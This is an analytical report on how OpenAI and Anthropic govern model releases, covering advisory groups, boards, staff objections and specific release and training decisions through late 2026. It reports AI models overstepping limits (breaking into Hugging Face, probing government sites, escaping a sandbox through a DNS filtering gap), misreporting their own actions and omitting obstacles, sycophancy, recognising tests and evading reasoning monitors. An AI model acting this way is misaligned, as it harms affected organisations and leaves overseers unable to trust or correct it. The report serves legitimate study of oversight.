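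Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper investigation. This may include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. They might look for prompts that get past the model's refusals, known as jailbreaks, or play the part of a rogue AI agent to see whether the monitoring catches them. Red-teamers can be human experts, such as biologists, or automated systems.

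Red-teaming is better at finding weaknesses than at proving there are none. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be 1%, since that rate would produce 300 straight failures about 5% of the time. At that rate, if users made a million similar attempts, 10,000 might succeed. OpenAI accepts a version of this point, because it treats the capabilities its tests bring out as a lower bound on what a model can do.

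If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The recommendation goes to Altman or someone he designates, who decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.

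### Advisers who cannot filibuster

Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leaders may renew, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The leaders can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The last clause has a reasonable purpose. If the group could delay a release by asking for one more test, it would have a veto in practice, and leaders may need to withdraw a dangerous model before the group can meet. But OpenAI could have set the group a deadline, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for differing opinions, and still required leaders to hear its advice before a release. Appendix B currently allows the chief executive to release a model before the group has finished.

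The one-year terms add to the imbalance, because a member who opposes a release may need reappointment a few months later from the people who wanted it. The director of Naval Reactors, by contrast, has an eight-year term that is hard to cut short.

An override at OpenAI would also be harder for outsiders to see than one at NASA. In 2006, NASA's safety chief and chief engineer refused to concur on the flight certificate, Michael Griffin overruled them, and the press reported it. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for a major release, but not the group's recommendation.

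### What changed between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI published the first version of the framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It had the same advisory group and ban on filibusters, and it also gave the chief executive the final decision. The 2025 revision mostly changed who gets information and how much outsiders check.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the group | By leaders, in consultation with the board | By leaders |
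| What the board receives | Monthly risk reports and the group's cases, without having to ask | A view of the process, and any reports it requires |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |
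| Standard for release | Risk of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Directors can reverse only the decisions they know about, so the second row may matter most. The 2025 version lets them demand reports, but they have to know when to ask. The effect of the new release standard is harder to judge. Under the old standard, staff scored a model by rerunning the capability tests with its safeguards in place, a method OpenAI now considers flawed. The two written reports probably give the advisers better evidence than a score did. But the word "sufficiently" in the new standard leaves more to the judgment of the chief executive, who makes the decision.

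Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the revision, while others, including former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, were critical. In 2023, OpenAI had planned to test versions of each model that it had trained further for misuse. The 2025 text mentions such training only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release. A new clause also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The chief executive would decide whether OpenAI had met these conditions.

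In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk until further safeguards reduce that risk. Important changes go to the board's safety committee and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days.

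The new document refers back to Appendix B for the release decision. California can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but a chief executive would not break OpenAI's framework just by overruling the advisers.

OpenAI has since outgrown its 2025 framework. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company also found signs that another, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. In 2025 it had expected to do that before any model became Critical, but it rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, according to *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. At the end of September, OpenAI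 was still working on rules for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier training run continues, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The August announcement included one rule that favors caution more than anything in Appendix B. If automated monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This resembles a stop-work right because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which Thiokol's managers failed to do. However, the rule is triggered by automated monitoring rather than an employee's concern, and it does not apply to the decision to release a model.

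OpenAI's oversight also depends on monitoring being switched on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

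### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

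Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had a deal to return. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

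A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the firing came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said later that year that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who do not trust what the chief executive tells them cannot judge the company's releases either.

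A month after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the first Preparedness Framework gave it the right to reverse his decisions. TechFinitive's *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman* presented this as a new check on him. This power is milder than the one the board had just used. A delayed release hurts employees much less than losing the chief executive and perhaps their share sale, so they might not revolt over a delay as they did over the firing. But that revolt showed that people who are able to leave can defeat a board with full legal authority, and later directors will presumably remember that.

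### The safety committee and the attorneys general

The board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and at first Altman and several of his senior staff sat on it. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee gained authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it also meets the safety and security teams, which gives it a source of information besides Altman.

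State officials strengthened the committee in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to object to the change. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Delaware's attorney general said the committee would stay with the nonprofit and could stop a product release. The nonprofit also kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

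The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, requires the company's directors to consider only its mission when they decide safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the directors may not weigh shareholders' profits. This duty binds directors, but Appendix B gives the release decision to the chief executive. Altman was also a director when OpenAI signed, and it is less clear whether the duty covers what he decides as chief executive.

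The campaign group Not For Private Gain, which had opposed OpenAI's original plan, still thought the restructuring contrary to the charity's purpose, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The 2023 firing was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, so it hardly answers his point. The attorneys general can at least object from outside OpenAI if the nonprofit gives up its powers, and their agreements provide for regular meetings with its board and senior staff.

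The committee's independence depends partly on whether its members also sit on the company's board. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the nonprofit's directors sat on both boards. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI one year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who serve only on the nonprofit's board. Kolter was the first. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended, was appointed in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. If both stay off the company's board and no one else has left it, OpenAI has only the required two. They could not outvote the other directors on the full nonprofit board, but they may have more influence on the committee because it can itself stop a release.

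The committee's power is closer to a veto than the Safety Advisory Group's, because Altman cannot overrule the committee. But its approval is not required, so a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

Both the advisers and the directors depend on the staff who test the models. The 2023 framework assigned much of this work to a Preparedness team, which also wrote the monthly reports to the board. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. According to the newspaper, OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

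OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

The two sides agree that different people now lead the work on different risks, so they are partly arguing about what counts as a team. Constantin argued that no single team had a complete view of the risks any more. Jain may combine the findings herself, but she is responsible for safety in general, so a specialist who objects to a release may now have to persuade a manager with many other duties. The change does not seem to break any written rule, because Appendix B of the 2025 framework does not assign the Preparedness team a role.

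### What other employees can do

Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, or a concern about how the company is carrying it out, under the Raising Concerns policy it published in October 2024. Staff can also use an anonymous hotline. The company promises to track and investigate reports and to take proportionate action on those it substantiates, but it does not promise to hold back a release while it investigates.

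The policy is more useful to an employee who thinks OpenAI skipped a test than to one who thinks the company ran every test but misjudged the danger. NASA's Formal Dissent process covers the second kind of objection, which can go as high as the Administrator. The Preparedness Framework provides no such appeal to the chief executive or the board's committee.

Staff can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. An employee could then tell if leaders had overridden their advisers, for example by releasing a model unchanged after the group found its safeguards inadequate. But OpenAI sets no deadline for providing the summary, so it might arrive after the release.

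## OpenAI's releases from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra: when objections counted

OpenAI does not promise to publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so the evidence on whether objections change its releases comes from press reports, former employees and the company's own explanations. As with Challenger, an objection counts here only if someone recorded it beforehand and it was the stated reason the launch changed.

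| Episode | Planned date | Who objected beforehand | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Late 2022 | Nobody on record | Microsoft | The test ran without the required approval |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Staff unhappy with the time allowed for tests | OpenAI's leaders | Released on the planned date |
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI, no individual named | Released, then withdrawn within days |
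| Training pauses | None | Nobody on record | OpenAI, no individual named | Training stopped twice in 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Researchers who tested the model | OpenAI, no individual named | Cancelled |

Only the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to passing.

### The GPT-4 test that skipped the safety board

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before the public used them. Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval.

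Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 that the safety board had not reviewed beforehand, so the missing approval is hard to dispute. Kokotajlo also said that the safety board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop the wider release. Those claims are based on what he heard inside OpenAI.

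According to a 2025 account by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's directors found out by accident when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned it at the meeting. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

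Approval was formally required, but Microsoft had the model and could go ahead without it. A naval reactor, by contrast, stays shut down until the director of Naval Reactors gives permission. The India test does not meet the first condition for a changed outcome, because the people who might have objected did not know there was anything to object to.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the Preparedness team's safety tests into one week and had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper anonymously. A member of the Preparedness team agreed that the schedule had been tight but said a week had been enough to finish the tests. A spokeswoman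 denied that the company had cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

It is still unclear whether the shorter testing missed anything. In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that a post-launch analysis had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated persuasion as a borderline medium risk and the other tracked risks as low. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release models rated medium, so the company could say it had followed its own rules.

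Less testing time also makes finding no failures weaker evidence. A tester who finds none in 300 attempts can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but one who has time for only 60 attempts can rule out only rates above about 5%. Both would report no failures, and an executive reading a summary might not notice the difference.

The staff's complaints are credible because OpenAI confirmed the tight schedule, but nobody has published an objection dated before the launch or shown that anyone formally asked for more time. OpenAI released GPT-4o on the day it had chosen, and a safety team has little authority to delay a launch that company leaders have already celebrated.

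### The update that felt slightly off

The evidence for the next episode is better because OpenAI described its own mistake. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users and, in OpenAI's words, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a long explanation on 2 May.

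The update had done well in automated tests, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand had said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the good test results and a few testers' impressions. It went with the test results. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote.

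That November, The New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's personality had found the new version too eager to flatter and to keep conversations going, and had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI's A/B tests were poor evidence on this point because they measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery at the time. The company also thought the update's training had caused part of the problem by giving new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The evidence that outweighed the testers was therefore biased toward the fault they had noticed, whereas the data Thiokol's managers had looked at was only inconclusive.

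OpenAI overrode the testers' objection and later withdrew the update because of what happened after the release, so the objection did not change the outcome. It may have changed later ones, though. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. That promise would have covered much of what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra seventeen months later.

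### Two pauses in training

Before 2026, the public disputes at OpenAI were about releases. In 2026, its unreleased models began to cause harm from inside its own tests, and the company twice stopped training some of them.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first pause to July, after one of the models broke into Hugging Face. The press covered it on 18 August, when OpenAI explained its new approach. In TIME, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the pause covered only some training.

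The second pause came on Friday 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. One group had found developer keys for a Department of Education database but collected only public information. Others had taken public documents from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted them elsewhere without being asked. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI did not confirm this.

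The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports a different trigger for the pause in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). According to the article, OpenAI announced the pause in a document about an incident on 20 September. An agent working on a search task in a closed test environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. The company closed the gap and said it would abandon that training run and start a new one.

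The agent had learned this kind of escape even though its training already penalized it, which is probably why OpenAI promised more changes to the training as well as better filters. The pause also covered evaluations and any use of the latest models with outside tools, but not the public ChatGPT service.

The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to anyone, so a training run or an internal test can amount to a launch. But the two pauses don't meet the test for a changed outcome, because no staff objection is on record and OpenAI was responding to incidents that had already happened.

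The pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt expensive work without an order from a court or regulator. It kept the decision to restart for itself, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It published a system card for a new frontier model less than eight weeks later, so at least some work on its strongest models soon continued.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: what the tests found

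Three days after the second pause began, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October as an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest public model. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it afterwards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Models that are never released usually leave no public trace, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have announced this cancellation without the newspaper's report.

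Saachi Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately. Ray adds that it would go beyond a request without asking for further directions. Jain said this was partly a side effect of an improvement, as the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks.

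These two faults are worse together than separately, because a user who is told that an agent overstepped may be able to undo the damage. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 1% of tasks and hides this in a tenth of those cases (both figures are invented). Its user would then be unaware of a problem in 1 task out of 1,000. Doubling both rates would quadruple this to 1 in 250.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was not an obviously safe standard of comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, called it better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it had received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. On the day the cancellation became public, however, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than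 earlier OpenAI models, for example by inventing fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. If the institute's simulations are a fair guide, GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of a model that already had a serious problem with acting without authorization.

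Press reports disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled or only postponed the release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Both are partly right, because the version due in October never came out, but OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model.

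The decision also applied only to Astra, the largest model. On 26 October, OpenAI published a safety assessment of a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Terra respected warnings and avoided deceiving users. By early November, the company's website also listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models.

### Who stopped it

In its available statements, OpenAI does not identify who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision was up to Altman or someone he had designated, although the board's safety committee could also have halted the release.

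Several accounts fit what is known. Altman may have accepted a recommendation from the advisory group or delegated the decision to a senior manager such as Jain. The safety team may also have withdrawn the model before the advisory group met. OpenAI was already used to stopping models on such grounds, having introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" for GPT-6 Astra that a model had to pass before employees could use it internally. Nothing public suggests that the board intervened, and Jain's description of the model as falling slightly short sounds more like a failed test than an order from directors.

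The uncertainty is greater because the failure was deception, and the framework's thresholds concern dangerous capabilities. Deception alone does not put a model over a threshold, though the advisory group could treat it as a weakness in the safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over deception fits the case better, but it did not specify who would block them.

OpenAI has not published the scores from the two evaluations or the minimum score it required. A system card normally accompanies a release, so GPT-6.1 Astra did not get one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but asked for a way to find out how the company had made it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information released did not show how likely the model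 was to cause harm.

This episode almost fully passes the test for a changed outcome, lacking only a dated objection that outsiders can read. OpenAI had planned a release in October. Beaumont reported that the company's researchers had voiced the concerns, and Wheatley (2026), in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, places those concerns during internal testing, before the planned date. The release did not happen, and the head of safety gave the test results as the reason.

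But nobody has described a disagreement between Altman and the safety team. If they drew the same conclusion from the same bad results, the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a failed test can stop a release at OpenAI, but not that staff could stop a release Altman wanted. NASA's delay of the STS-119 shuttle flight is stronger evidence on that point, because two organizations there objected on the record.

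### The pressure from outside

OpenAI made the decision during a very difficult week. It had just disclosed the incidents on government websites and paused its training. On the same Monday, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had sued the company in June over ChatGPT's safety, asked a state court to stop it from developing new models without independent safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman responded by citing the training pause, so restraint had become useful in the company's legal defense. Brockman was also due at a White House meeting on AI the next day.

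Investors gave OpenAI reasons both to release Astra 6.1 and to scrap it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, saw signs that financial markets were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which would have made OpenAI reluctant to announce another problem. Another attack by one of its models would probably have hurt the company's planned share sale more than a missed release, but an attack was only possible, while a missed release was certain to do some harm.

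The cancellation left OpenAI with one fewer product it could show at its annual developer conference the next morning, and some customers said online that they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected others to call the cancellation a stunt to make the technology seem powerful. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, given these setbacks and the unflattering details Jain gave.

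The public record doesn't show how much the test results mattered and how much the scandal did. In the roughly comparable case of the 2025 update, testers had only impressions to set against good numbers, and OpenAI released the model. In 2026 the bad results were numerical, and the company was under attack for the same kind of behavior that the tests had found. A fair guess is that the test results were the reason for stopping and that the scandal made them harder to explain away. If so, without the scandal OpenAI might have released the model with a paragraph of warnings.

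### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next Astra model in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects, alongside a cheaper one called Sol.

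Most of the changes OpenAI emphasized were to the protections around the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened internal security against human misuse and unauthorized behavior by the models. After finding that the new models were easier to jailbreak, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It also added monitoring and alignment checks because GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the High threshold for speeding up AI research. Like GPT-6 Astra, the model was rated Critical for hacking.

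The results were mixed on the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially on agentic tasks, which suggests the company had reversed most of GPT-6.1's decline. But the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and accurate reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. The system card has a page on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

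OpenAI may have good reasons for treating the two cases differently. Omitting an obstacle from a report is usually less serious than hiding an unauthorized action, and the new model may have omitted less than GPT-6.1 did. Without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can check. The public also can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September.

Comparing each model with the previous one is a weak standard, because small increases in misbehavior can add up. If each new model were allowed to misbehave 5% more often than the last and still count as similar, ten releases could raise the rate by about 63%. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned already, and he thinks a similar score from a more capable model means OpenAI is losing ground.

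The tests are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, it could pass the evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and be no safer. Mowshowitz expects that monitoring a model's reasoning will soon stop being useful where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

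This weakens the position of OpenAI's objectors. The researchers who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra relied on tests that showed a clear fault. If later models learn to pass those tests, the researchers will be in the same position as the expert testers in 2025, who suspected a problem despite good test results. OpenAI promised then that qualitative concerns could block a launch, but no public case yet shows whether it would keep that promise when the test results look good.

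### Who should judge

Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to make it. He called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to judge whether its own models are safe enough to release. Companies gain from having the best model on the market, and a rival might use OpenAI's delay to get ahead. He also argued that OpenAI had earned little trust, because its models had repeatedly broken out of its test environments and it had reportedly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield likewise wanted governments to write enforceable rules. Baronchelli compared the case to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone debated whether such a product should go on sale.

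There is still a good case for crediting OpenAI. No law required it to hold the model back, customers were waiting, and users might not have noticed the faults for months. Only people with access to the unreleased model could have found them in time, so outside review would still depend on internal researchers doing good work and speaking freely. If critics treat every cancellation as a confession or a publicity stunt, the next manager considering one will have less reason to go through with it, and even less to disclose it.

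The critics and the defenders are mostly answering different questions. OpenAI deserves credit for what it did in September, but outsiders can infer fairly little from that about what it will do when a similar result comes at a more convenient time. Drug companies run their own trials and sometimes abandon drugs voluntarily, as Pfizer did with torcetrapib, but when they want to go ahead with a drug, a regulator can see the data. OpenAI could narrow this gap without waiting for a law by publishing the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the two evaluations side by side and naming the person who made each decision.

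## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the trust and the staff

Anthropic gives one safety official more formal power than OpenAI gives its whole Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve the company's assessment of the dangers its models pose. An independent trust also chooses most of the board. Anthropic has held back or restricted models several times, but it has cited test results and its leaders' judgment as the reasons, so it is hard to tell how much an employee's objection counts.

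### Who approves a launch

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company bases its decisions on a Risk Report that it publishes every three to six months. The report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Staff experts draft it, and other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that depend on it.

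| Who | Role under version 3.4 | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Staff experts and internal critics | Draft the Risk Report and comment on it | Advisory |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves the report and relevant release decisions | Required sign-off |
| Chief executive | Approves the report with the officer | Required sign-off |
| Board of directors | Receives the report and the internal comments after approval | Required sign-off only if a comparison with rivals is a major part of the case |
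| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the same documents and approves the choice of outside reviewers | Same as the board |
| Outside reviewers | Publish comments on the report | Advisory |

On paper, the policy requires the officer's consent, but it has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can name a new officer, the current officer's refusal to sign is no more binding than Allan McDonald's was at Thiokol.

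The policy does not bar the officer from holding another executive job, and past officers have held one. The first, co-founder Sam McCandlish, was also chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Both helped lead the research that produces the models. The Columbia board criticized a similar overlap at Johnson Space Center.

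Naval Reactors also combines safety and delivery in one person, but its director doesn't own part of the shipyard. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares before the company went public in November, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), each co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, although all seven have pledged to give 80% away. A co-founder is also much harder to intimidate than an ordinary safety manager. An officer like Kaplan could probably refuse a launch and keep the job, so the more serious doubt is whether such an officer would want to refuse.

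Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, but when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish one after concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. That is a long time, because the model may already be writing the company's code. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

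The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must approve the report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger competitors' models already pose. Executives who would rather not ask the trust therefore have a reason to argue instead that the risk is low in absolute terms. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the marginal risk argument played a major role, but the officer's duties include judgment calls on interpretation.

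### What the trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, but shareholders normally choose a company's directors, and they may care mainly about profit. To address this, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. A special class of stock lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

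Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In late October 2026, four of the five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees would depend on others to explain whether a model's safeguards work, and the policy has required regular briefings for them only since April 2026.

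The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no vote on other shareholder business, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the filing also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee alarmed by an imminent launch would have to persuade the directors to stop it or help replace them. At OpenAI, the board's safety committee can halt a release itself.

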